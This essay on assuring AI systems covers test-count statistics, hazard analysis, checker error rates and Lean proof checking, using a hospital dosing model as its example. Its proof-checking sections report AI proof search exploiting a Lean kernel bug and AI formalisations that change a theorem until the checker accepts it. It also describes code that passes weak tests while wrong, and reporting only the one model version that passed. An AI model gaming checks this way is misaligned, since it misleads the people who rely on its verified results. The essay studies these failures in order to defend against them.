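The FDA had still not made the draft final in late 2026. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the agency's own page on the subject, calls it a draft, and so does IntuitionLabs' *FDA Draft Guidance on AI in Drug Development Explained* (2026), a vendor's guide updated on 22 October. Henderson, in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, notes that the comment period closed in April 2025. The agency's commissioner and its chief AI officer have both since left, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI.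 Will that change?*, reports doubts about who now leads its AI work. This may matter less than it seems. As a speaker explains in Troutman's *Navigating FDAs 2025 AI Guidance* (2025), a law firm's transcript, some FDA drafts stay drafts for years and companies look to them anyway. (Anyone searching for a final version should also try "super intelligence", the term that FDA (2026) now uses for AI under an executive order.)

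### Writing a claim that can fail

"The system suggests clinically appropriate doses" is a poor claim, because two pharmacists could look at the same dose and disagree about whether it counts. The hospital might write this instead:

> For adults on the general wards with a weight and a kidney test recorded in the past 48 hours, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the dose lines that reach a nurse will give a daily amount outside the range on the drug's label for that patient's weight and kidney function.

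A single dose line can now count against the claim, and everyone can agree when one does. The opening words exclude patients without a recent kidney test, so the system has to withhold its suggestion for them. The phrase "that reach a nurse" means the claim covers the model together with any checks on its output before that point. Each dose is judged against the label.

The claim also leaves a lot out. A dose within the label's range can still be dangerous if the patient is allergic to the drug or takes another one that interacts with it. Hazard analysis should determine whether those dangers need their own claims.

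### Listing what could go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby define a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. HAZOP is an established way to find hazards. A group takes each output of a system and works through a list of guidewords, asking what might happen if the output were late, wrong, absent and so on. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding phrases such as "is a lie" and "is biased".

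If the dose line is late, the nurse may repeat yesterday's dose, and if it is absent, the nurse may assume that no drug is due. A line that "is a lie" could be one that cites a kidney test the laboratory never ran. It would fool a pharmacist who relied on the cited result without opening the record. This hazard is easy to overlook because conventional software seldom makes up evidence.

Serious failures can also happen when every part works as intended. Suppose the model writes its doses at 11, the nurse gives them at 11.30 and the laboratory reports the day's kidney tests at noon. Each patient then gets a dose based on the previous day's results. System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, is a method for finding hazards of this kind that includes the people and organisations around the software in the analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues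 applied it to a machine-learning system that monitors prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

Remedies introduce new hazards. Engineers who install a fire suppression system have to consider what happens when it fails, as does a hospital whose program for blocking doses blocks an urgent one. Analysts therefore repeat the analysis after each change until they find nothing new. Even then, the analysis depends on their skill, and there is no test for whether it is complete.

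Aviation's record suggests that this is where the effort should go. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. The problems have been in the requirements themselves. In the fatal 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. This agrees with the NASA engineer's judgement about software accidents in general. Verification could still be hard with AI, since aircraft makers verify software slowly and expensively, and they understand how it works.

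A company that sells a general-purpose model can't do this analysis for its customers, because it doesn't know where they will use the model. The hospital knows when its laboratory returns results and when its nurses do their rounds, so it has to do the analysis.

### Deciding how often is tolerable

Suppose the wards produce 200 dose lines a day, or 73,000 a year. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 73 wrong doses a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm they do, so the hospital might accept 1 in 1,000 for any dose outside the label's range but allow only 1 in 100,000 for a tenfold overdose.

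The error rate of the people who do the job now is an obvious starting point for setting the rate an AI system must meet, but the public may demand a much lower one. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster, although roughly 3,200 people are killed on German roads each year. They infer that self-driving cars may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. A figure like this is a judgement about what the people who bear the risk will accept, so no statistical method can supply it, but statistics can be used to work out how much evidence it requires.

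### How many tests a rate needs

Let *p* be the chance that the system fails on any one test, and suppose that the tests are independent. The chance that it passes one test is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it passes *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean run, the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

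*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A claim of 1 in 1,000 therefore needs 2,995 tests without a failure. If the hospital wants to allow for one failure, it has to plan for about 4,740 tests, and for two failures, about 6,300.

The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the system failed once in 1,000 times or more often, a run this long without a failure would happen at most 5 per cent of the time. It isn't the probability that the system meets the claim, which also depends on how plausible the claim was before the tests.

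By the same rule, even a large number of test miles can prove little about safety. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) cites the 1.4 million miles of self-driving tests that Google reported to the US Congress. Even if none of those tests had involved a death, the rule would put the upper bound on the death rate at about one per 470,000 miles. That is roughly 200 times the rate for American drivers, which was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than theirs.

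### When the count is valid

The rule holds only if the tests resemble real use. Bloomfield and Rushby say that testers must draw them at random from the *operational profile*, the pattern of cases the system will receive in use. For the hospital, that means sampling from its own patients and not from a textbook. Difficult cases picked to expose a particular hazard are a good way to find faults, but they don't belong in the 3,000, because a failure rate measured on a mixture of picked and random cases doesn't estimate the failure rate in real use.

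A random sample also gives little evidence about rare groups. If one patient in ten has poor kidney function, about 300 of the 3,000 tests will involve such patients, and finding no errors in those tests supports a bound of only 1 in 100 for them. To claim 1 in 1,000 for that group, the hospital needs about 3,000 tests from that group.

Independence can fail without anyone noticing. If the 3,000 dose lines come from 600 patients with five lines each, and the model's errors come from misreading a patient's record, each patient's five lines will tend to be right or wrong together. If they always are, the hospital has in effect run only 600 tests, and its bound is 1 in 200.

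Testers also need a correct *test oracle*, a source for the right result of each test. On the ward this might be a pharmacist with the full record. If the pharmacist recognises only half of the wrong doses, a clean run of 3,000 tests gives no more evidence than a clean run of 1,500 with a perfect oracle. A pharmacist who also wrongly faults one good dose in 500 will report about six false failures in 3,000 tests. Someone will then have to decide which failures were real, and will have a strong incentive to dismiss them all.

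Finally, future conditions have to be like past ones. An update from the model's supplier or a new kind of patient can invalidate the count, though evidence from before the change may keep some of its value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a self-driving car moves to an area with fewer adverse conditions and completes 200 scenarios there without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises confidence in the car's safety only from 84.4 to about 89.9 per cent.

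### When no amount of testing is enough

For the most dangerous failures, testing alone would take impractically long. US rules require catastrophic failures of a commercial aircraft to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole operational life of all aircraft of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which implies a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per hour. They argue that supporting such a rate by testing alone would take about a billion hours of operation, or 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take more than a century.

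Even this is a low standard of proof, because the calculation rests on the rule that a system which has run for *n* hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another *n* hours. By the 3/*n* rule, 95 per cent confidence would take three times as long, or over 340,000 years.

Aircraft do get certified, though, because engineers can combine test results with what they learned from examining the design. The usual way to combine such evidence is Bayesian inference, which starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in. But nobody can justify a complete prior. An engineer may be able to defend "I am 90 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000", but not an exact probability for each possible rate.

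*Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only the part of a prior that the engineer can defend, and fills in the rest as unfavourably as possible. Zhao and colleagues worked out a version for self-driving cars that also applies to the ward. Suppose the hospital wants to claim a rate of at most *p* = 1 in 1,000. After studying the conventional program that blocks doses outside the label's range, its engineers are θ = 90 per cent confident that the complete system achieves a rate of at most ε = 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior then puts a 90 per cent chance on a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst that fits the engineers' belief, and a 10 per cent chance on a rate just above 1 in 1,000. A much higher rate would be less of a worry, because the tests would soon reveal it.

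Now suppose that 830 tests produce no failure. A system with the lower rate would manage this 92.0 per cent of the time, and one with the higher rate 43.6 per cent of the time. The probability that the system meets the claim is therefore

(0.9 × 0.920) / (0.9 × 0.920 + 0.1 × 0.436) = 0.95

So 830 tests do the work of 2,995, although the 95 per cent is now the probability of the claim itself, which is a different thing from the classical 95 per cent. For a required confidence *c*, the number of clean tests is approximately

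*n* = ln[ *c*/(1 − *c*) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (*p* − ε)

With a prior confidence of only 10 per cent, the hospital would need about 5,710 tests, nearly twice as many as under the classical rule. The same pattern holds for Zhao and colleagues' cars. If engineers are 90 per cent confident beforehand that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, they need 69 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If they are 10 per cent confident, they need 476 million.

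The result therefore depends heavily on the prior, and nothing in the formula corrects an inflated one. With θ at 95 per cent, it requires no tests. The formula does limit what anyone can claim, because no amount of testing will support a rate better than ε. But with an opaque model, confidence in ε has to come mainly from the simpler safety systems around it, as Zhao and colleagues suggest. The hospital's figure of 90 per cent would be reasonable only if the blocking program could catch nearly every kind of wrong dose.

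### Deploying in stages

Staged deployment further reduces the evidence needed at the start. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives an early statement of the idea, using the example of the Airbus A320 family, which had by then made more than 62 million flights. Tests before certification might include about a thousand flights. But at certification, the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months of operation, when few aircraft will be flying. If those months pass without a failure, they provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet will be larger.

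Bloomfield and Rushby quantify this. If engineers are 95 per cent confident from the design that a system has no faults, then *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. Ten thousand such hours of testing, about six weeks with ten copies, would therefore support a first year of 100,000 hours. If that year also passed without a failure, it would support a million hours in the next. If the fleet's hours grew tenfold each year, they would reach a billion in the fifth.

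AI weakens the first link in this chain. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that nobody can expect self-driving software to be free of faults, since it relies on imperfect machine learning. The tenfold gain depends on the possibility that the software has no faults, so engineers cannot simply assume the same gain for a language model. They can still deploy in stages with the weaker kind of prior, confidence that the failure rate is low. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme for cars that ties each stage of deployment to a conservative bound on failures over a limited future period.

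The safety engineer Philip Koopman accepts staged deployment when there is a justified prior, but objects when it rests only on tests and accumulating experience. He also points out that the first users face more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this, but consider staged deployment ethical because the estimated risk is tolerable from the start and then falls. Their argument is only as sound as the prior behind that first estimate. Where the prior is weak, the hospital would do better to have a pharmacist work out every dose independently during the first stage than to make its first patients bear the uncertainty. Those patients would keep their present protection, and each line would add one more test to the count.

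### From a checker's errors to the errors that remain

The hospital's claim is about the dose lines that reach a nurse, so it depends on the checker as well as the model. Three rates determine the outcome. The model's error rate, *e*, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The checker's *false accept rate*, *a*, is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and its *false reject rate*, *r*, is the share of correct outputs it rejects. Suppose that *e* = 5 per cent, *a* = 10 per cent and *r* = 2 per cent, and the model produces 10,000 dose lines.

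| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Right | 9,310 | 190 | 9,500 |
| Total | 9,360 | 640 | 10,000 |

The *residual error rate*, the share of accepted outputs that are still wrong, is 50 out of 9,360, or about 0.53 per cent. In general, the accepted wrong outputs make up a share *ea* of everything the model produces, and the accepted right ones make up (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*), so

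residual error rate = *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*))

Among the 640 rejections, 190 are false alarms, or about 30 per cent.

A checker that catches nine errors in ten still leaves the hospital with about five times as many errors as its limit of 1 in 1,000 allows. To meet the limit with this model, the checker's false accept rate has to fall from 10 per cent to below 1.9 per cent. If the checker can't improve, the model's error rate has to fall below 1 per cent.

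Showing that a checker is this good takes about as much evidence as testing the whole system. By the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule, the checker must catch all of about 160 wrong outputs to show that its false accept rate is below 1.9 per cent. At one error in 20 lines, the hospital has to examine about 3,200 lines to find that many. Planting errors is quicker, but a checker may catch planted errors more easily than the model's own, especially if the checker and the model tend to make the same mistakes.

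If a hospital buys a better model but keeps the same checker, fewer errors get through, but a larger share of the checker's alarms are false. If *e* falls to 1 per cent, the residual error rate drops to about 0.1 per cent. But 198 of the 288 lines the checker now rejects are right, so false alarms rise to 69 per cent of rejections. Staff who find that most alarms are false may start to override them, which would push the checker's false accept rate above 10 per cent. All three rates can also change when the system moves to a new setting.

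### How claims and targets go wrong

The table also shows that a vague claim about accuracy can have several meanings. The model is right 95 per cent of the time, the checker reaches the correct verdict 97.6 per cent of the time, and 99.5 per cent of the accepted lines are right. A salesperson could truthfully call the same system "95 per cent accurate", "almost 98 per cent accurate" or "over 99 per cent accurate", so the hospital has to ask what the percentage refers to.

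Treating a benchmark score as a failure rate is another common mistake. A model that answers 95 per cent of medical exam questions correctly could have an *e* above or below 5 per cent on the ward, and the score doesn't show which. Exam writers choose questions to separate good students from weak ones, not to represent the hospital's patients. They also supply all the facts a student needs, while patients' records have gaps.

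Operating statistics can mislead in the same way. Companies that test self-driving cars count *disengagements*, the times control passes to the human driver. Zhao and colleagues warn that reading a falling rate as growing safety is wrong and potentially dangerous. A driver who trusts the car may fail to take over when necessary, which lowers the count but increases the danger. Treating the count as a measure of safety also rewards companies for lowering it.

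Targets lose their meaning when people set them after seeing the results. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes the ordinary workflow, in which developers derive performance criteria from the requirements, measure the model's errors on separate data, and go back to the data or the training if the model fails. Going back is sensible, but repeated attempts weaken the evidence even if the target stays the same. A model that fails once in 1,000 times on average has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. If the developers try ten such versions, each on fresh tests, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass. If they report only that one, the hospital sees a perfect record of 3,000 tests. The record of departures that the FDA asks for in step 6 would reveal the other nine, provided the plan specified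 how many attempts there would be.

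## Checking by proof, calculation and test

Once the hospital has written down its claim and its targets, it has to choose its checkers. Mechanical checkers leave the least to anyone's judgement. A program can check a proof or redo a calculation, and where neither is possible, someone can run the output and see what it does. Mathematics has the strictest of these checkers, but in 2026 it also supplied the clearest examples of a strict checker accepting something other than what people thought they had submitted.

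### How a proof assistant works

A short induction proves that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every natural number *n*. The claim holds for *n* = 0 because 6 divides 0. Going from *n* to *n* + 1 adds 3*n*(*n* + 1), which is also divisible by 6 because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. A mathematician accepts this argument at a glance, but a *proof assistant* such as Lean needs much more detail. According to Lean's textbook, every step must rest on earlier definitions and theorems, and ultimately on basic axioms and rules.

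In Lean, a person or an AI writes the proof in fairly high-level commands, and a large program called the elaborator expands them into a *proof object*, a full record that lists each step with the rule that permits it. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, then checks this record and accepts or rejects it. Even many mistakes in the elaborator do no harm, because the kernel checks everything the elaborator produces.

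The same goes for an AI that looks for proofs. If it tries to prove that 12 divides *n*³ − *n*, which is false for *n* = 2, the kernel will reject every attempt, no matter how many it submits or how fluent they are. As Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) put it in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, an error in the untrusted finder can make a check fail, but it cannot make a false statement pass.

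That assumes the kernel has no bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1. Lean's kernel accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), traces this to a missing check that allowed a proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows. The file also passed nanoda, a separate kernel by another programmer, because Kumar's copy of nanoda was a week out of date and contained an unrelated bug. A program that searches for anything the checker will accept may find bugs in the checker as well as proofs. If both kernels are current, a second one makes this much harder, since one file then has to exploit two bugs.

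Bugs outside the kernel can mislead people too, because the tick marks Lean shows on screen also depend on other code. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical few-line proof with Lean's blue ticks beside it. The fault was in a low-level function that cuts up text.

### Certificates and verified code

Other software can separate finding from checking in the same way. Suppose a solver reports that 2*x*² + 2*xy* + 5*y*² is never negative. Trying values of *x* and *y* could refute this but not prove it. If the solver also returns a *certificate*, such as the expression (*x* + *y*)² + *x*² + (2*y*)², a checker only has to multiply out the brackets and compare the result with the original, because a sum of squares can't be negative. Solvers often work in rounded decimals, so Eigner and colleagues' tool converts such certificates to exact fractions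 before Lean checks them. Failure to find a certificate doesn't prove that a polynomial is negative anywhere, since some polynomials that are never negative can't be written as a sum of squares.

Engineers can also prove that a program has a stated property on every possible input, and use a proof assistant to check the proof. In October 2026 Lean began to ship with four additional kernels, including con-leche, which is *formally verified* in this way. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the kernel and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, under close human supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. Verification has not made con-leche slow. It checks Mathlib, Lean's main library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

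The proof covers con-leche's code but not the compiler that turns it into machine instructions. So Lean's developers had AI translate con-leche into a second programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both versions to go unnoticed.

Engineers could use this method to prove that the hospital's dose-blocking program blocks every proposed dose above 1 mg per kilogram, whatever the patient's weight. That is far more than any set of tests could show. But the weight-only program meets that requirement, and its doses can still be wrong.

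Some requirements are also hard to state formally. *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (2026), a programmer's post on the blog baby steps, gives the example of a rule that a warning must appear prominently on every relevant form, where "prominently" has no mathematical definition. The post adds that people won't pay for a proof that costs more than the mistake it prevents. Its cheaper alternative is to have an AI agent write a file explaining why the code meets each requirement and listing the functions and tests it relied on. An automatic check confirms that the file exists and that its list is current, so the agent must look again whenever a listed function changes. The check cannot assess the agent's reasoning, so it works as a reminder but does little more.

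### The fidelity gap

Eigner and colleagues describe every check as a chain of three parts. The *claim* is what the author asserts, the *artefact* is what the tool runs on, and the *verdict* is what the tool reports. For the weight-only program, the claim is that the dose suits the patient, the artefact is a comparison of the dose with the patient's weight, and the verdict is "pass". A good tool makes the step from artefact to verdict reliable, but not the step from claim to artefact. In AI-generated research, an AI has usually written the artefact. The *fidelity gap* is the difference between the claim and the artefact.

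In any field, a report can claim more than was checked. A hospital's script might correctly find no wrong doses in the lines it read, but drop every line with a missing kidney test without warning. The hospital might then report no wrong doses among all 3,000 lines, including those the script never checked.

The best-documented cases come from *autoformalisation*, in which an AI translates ordinary mathematical writing into a language such as Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), which Eigner and colleagues draw on, gives a simple example. A user asks a chatbot to put the following argument into Lean: *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², so it is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The conclusion is true, but the factorisation is wrong, because at *x* = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. The chatbot used the right factorisation,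 (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result, which proves the theorem even though the user's argument for it is invalid.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in a major result, OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean version. One step in the paper takes a function *F*, constructs another function *N*⁻¹*F* from it, and bounds how fast the second one can vary:

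size of *N*⁻¹*F* up to its *m*-th derivatives ≤ constant × size of *F* up to its (*m* + 4)-th derivatives

The closest Lean result has *m* + 5 in place of *m* + 4, which makes it weaker because anyone who uses it has to control one more derivative of *F*. The two versions differ because they sum different infinite series. Another estimate differs in both its formula and its method of proof. The theorem stands because Lean proved it by a different route, but Lean never checked these steps of the paper. Bastounis and colleagues say that the paper still needs ordinary refereeing, though they don't say that the steps are wrong. Anyone who wants to reuse the paper's estimates needs that refereeing, but it isn't necessary just to know whether blow-up can happen.

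A translation can also change the theorem. If an AI reads "odd" as "prime" in the sentence "there are infinitely many odd numbers", it will produce a different true statement, and Lean, which has no access to the original sentence, will accept a proof of the new statement.

### What the undecidability result means

In a subtler example, a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. If the equation is *x* + *y* = *n*, it always has the solution *x* = *n*, *y* = 0, so no such *n* exists and *r* has no meaning. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 by convention when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

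A faithful translator would have to notice the problem and refuse, but Bastounis and colleagues show that no algorithm can do this for every equation. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no program can always tell whether an equation of this type has a solution in whole numbers. Even a machine that could answer that for each value of *n* would have to try *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and if every equation had a solution, it would go on forever without being able to report that no suitable *n* exists. This is roughly why the task is harder than the *halting problem* of telling, for every program, whether it will ever stop, which is the standard example of something no program can do. Other ambiguities are harder still, and there is no upper limit to how hard they can be.

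The result rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, a standard no human translator meets either. It still allows one that handles ordinary texts and answers "cannot tell" for the rest, or that writes "if such an *n* exists" into the formal statement. The known mistranslations have a simpler cause. An AI revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and no step in that process compares the translation with the original.

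Comparing formal statements with the original text helps only if the comparison is done well. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI models doing most of the checking for faithfulness. For one book, Meta reported that it had formalised 56 per cent of the target statements. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who looked through that book and could not find a single statement that had been formalised accurately.

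### Checking the statement at scale

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 mathematical problems. It soon withdrew three, leaving the 719 that Eigner and colleagues count. About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean formalisations, and OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to release more as they became available. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They also counted 14 papers that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics.

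A month later, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reported that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 of those cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, settles an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had published the code it had, without claiming that it always covered the main theorem. A reader who assumed so from "comes with Lean code" would have been wrong about one such paper in eight.

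Single results need the same care. In December OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns whether a certain kind of space can differ from an ordinary sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that Lean accepted one counterexample, while OpenAI claims infinitely many in the papers. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the further claims need their own check.

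A statement is harder to check when more of it is new. OpenAI's theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function takes nine lines to state and uses a definition from Mathlib, whose contents human experts have reviewed. By contrast, the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Someone would have to read these to be sure what the proof establishes, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have done so.

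Xena argues that the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that Axiom proved it. This argument has some merit, because a misstated theorem is often false. Xena gives the example of a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it will pass.

But a misstatement can also make a theorem easier to prove. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 gives 0. A formula that tests whether two primes add up to 20 by checking that their sum minus 20 is zero will therefore accept 3 and 3. A defect of this kind let the same pair pass for every even number, and six kernels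 accepted the proof. Karazoupis then checked 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, and the pair added up to only one of them.

One precaution is to have someone other than the prover write the statement. Comparator, a tool listed on Lean's package index Reservoir, checks that the proof in one file proves the statement in another and uses only axioms from a permitted list. This stops an AI from proving a different statement unnoticed. Comparator could not have caught Karazoupis's error, which was in the statement.

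Someone independent should also rerun the check, which can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, Xena's author first tried to check it on a machine with too little memory, and succeeded only after Anthropic provided access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Auditing for fidelity

Eigner and colleagues propose an audit that looks only at the step from claim to artefact. Before it starts, someone writes down the claim in the author's own words, lists every reading of anything ambiguous, and freezes the result. From then on, nobody may swap in an easier statement, add a hypothesis or loosen a tolerance without a person's approval. The auditor, who may be an AI, then goes through nine steps:

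1. Take the frozen target.
2. Extract the claims from the source again.
3. Record which artefact checks each claim, and how.
4. Run mechanical checks for known traps, such as gaps in a proof, extra axioms or an empty-set default.
5. Translate each artefact literally back into ordinary language.
6. Change one hypothesis, constant or piece of data at a time and rerun the check.
7. Compare the record from step 3 with the one the builders made.
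8. Log every mismatch and its severity.
9. Propose a verdict for each claim.

The auditor sees the target, the source and the final artefacts, but not the builders' reasoning, because reading it might lead the auditor to make the same mistake as the builders. In step 6, the auditor changes something that ought to matter and runs the check again. If the check still passes, the artefact never used the thing that changed. On the ward, an auditor could switch the patient's kidney result from healthy to failing. If the weight-only program still passes the same dose, it ignores kidney function.

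The five possible verdicts on a claim are faithful, proof changed, statement changed, undecided and not proven. The chatbot's repair of the faulty factorisation would count as "proof changed". If several apply, the auditor reports "statement changed" ahead of the others, because a reader would otherwise take the result as an answer to the author's question.

Eigner and colleagues tried the tools whose results go into this audit on two short claims. The first was that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every natural number *n*. The second was that the largest value of *xe*⁻ˣ, for *x* ≥ 0, is 0.37. An AI agent wrote code for each of three tools: Wolfram Language, which manipulates formulas; MATLAB, which also computes numerically; and Lean.

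The second claim is ambiguous because 0.37 could be exact or rounded. The agent's rules required it to test both readings, since the answer might depend on which was meant. The slope of *xe*⁻ˣ, (1 − *x*)*e*⁻ˣ, is zero at *x* = 1, where the function reaches its maximum of 1/*e*, or about 0.36788. Wolfram Language and Lean therefore refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, that the maximum lies between 0.365 and 0.375. MATLAB found the right point and value but could not establish that it was the maximum, so the agent recorded "inconclusive" for both readings. Only the author can say which reading was meant. If it was the exact one, the author should print 1/*e*.

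All three tools confirmed the first claim. MATLAB failed to prove it directly, so the agent's code split the natural numbers into six groups by their remainder on division by 6, and MATLAB checked each group. The literal translation back into English showed that a comment in the code justified the split, and that MATLAB had not checked that justification.

This demonstration covers only two easy claims, and Eigner and colleagues did not run the nine-step audit on it. They also have not measured how often their method catches a mismatch or how much of a reviewer's time it takes. One AI wrote the code for all three tools, so it could have misread a claim the same way three times. The tools would then have agreed without testing the original claim. AI checkers can also agree because they share a mistake.

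### Running the output

Most outputs are not theorems, but many can be checked by running them. A software test supplies an input and compares the program's result with an expected one. If the hospital tests its weight-only program on five patients with healthy kidneys, the program will pass all five tests.

AI-written code can pass its tests and still be wrong if the tests cover too few cases. Eigner and colleagues cite Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), who gave HumanEval, a standard benchmark of 164 short programming problems, about 80 times as many tests. GPT-4's share of correct solutions fell from 88.4 to 76.2 per cent. The programs were the same, so about one in seven of those first counted as correct were wrong.

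Better tests would still have missed some of what matters to software maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 changes written by AI. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for their tendency to reject some human-written changes. Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written. The AI agents dated from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. But the tests checked only whether the code behaved correctly on certain inputs, which isn't enough to show that a change is ready to merge.

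When running an output for real would be dangerous, a simulator can stand in. Suppose a doctor wants to know how much of a drug builds up in a patient who takes a dose *D* at regular intervals. If a fraction *f* of the drug is left when the next dose is due, the amount just after a dose approaches

*D* + *Df* + *Df*² + … = *D* / (1 − *f*)

Suppose healthy kidneys halve the amount of drug in the body every 6 hours, failing kidneys halve it every 24 hours, and anything above 200 mg is dangerous. For 80 mg every 12 hours, *f* is 0.25 with healthy kidneys, and the amount levels off at 107 mg. With failing kidneys, *f* is 0.71 and the amount reaches 273 mg. Giving the dose once a day lowers that to 160 mg. Running the simulation can reveal the dangerous dose without harming anyone, as long as the user enters the right half-life. If the user leaves it at 6 hours for a patient with failing kidneys,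 the simulation will show 107 mg when the actual amount would reach 273 mg.

Even with the right settings, a simulator shows only what happens in its model. Some researchers want to go further and prove that an AI's actions are safe within a formal model of the world. Bloomfield and Rushby consider these proposals, known as "Guaranteed Safe AI", speculative.

A laboratory measurement of how much of the drug is in the patient's blood doesn't depend on the model in this way. It still depends on the accuracy of the instrument and on whether the nurse took the sample just before or just after a dose. It also comes after the patient has started taking the drug, so the simulation is worth doing first. For a drug that an AI has designed, the problem is usually that the test doesn't directly check the claim that the drug helps patients. A test on cells in a dish can show only that the molecule blocks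 its target there.

### Testing when nobody knows the right answer

Tests need expected results, and often nobody has them. *Metamorphic testing*, which the computer scientist T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998, avoids this problem by checking how a program's answers relate to one another. For example, a programmer may not know the sine of 1.3 but knows that it must equal the sine of π − 1.3. If the program gives different values for the two, at least one is wrong.

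The hospital can do the same with its dosing model, without a pharmacist working out a single dose:

- Enter the weight as 176.4 pounds in place of 80 kilograms. The dose should stay the same.
- Reorder the entries in the patient's list of past illnesses. The dose should stay the same.
- Raise the weight from 80 to 88 kg. Each dose should rise by 10 per cent.
- Change the kidney result from healthy to failing. "Twice a day" should become "once a day".

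These tests take almost no effort to repeat on thousands of real records, and they can reveal some failures that language models are prone to, such as sensitivity to the order of the facts. The last test would catch the program that uses only weight, but only if someone thought to check kidney function. The hospital can also run a cruder test that doesn't depend on this, by varying each field in the record in turn and listing the ones that never affect the dose. A pharmacist who sees "kidney function" on that list will know that something is wrong.

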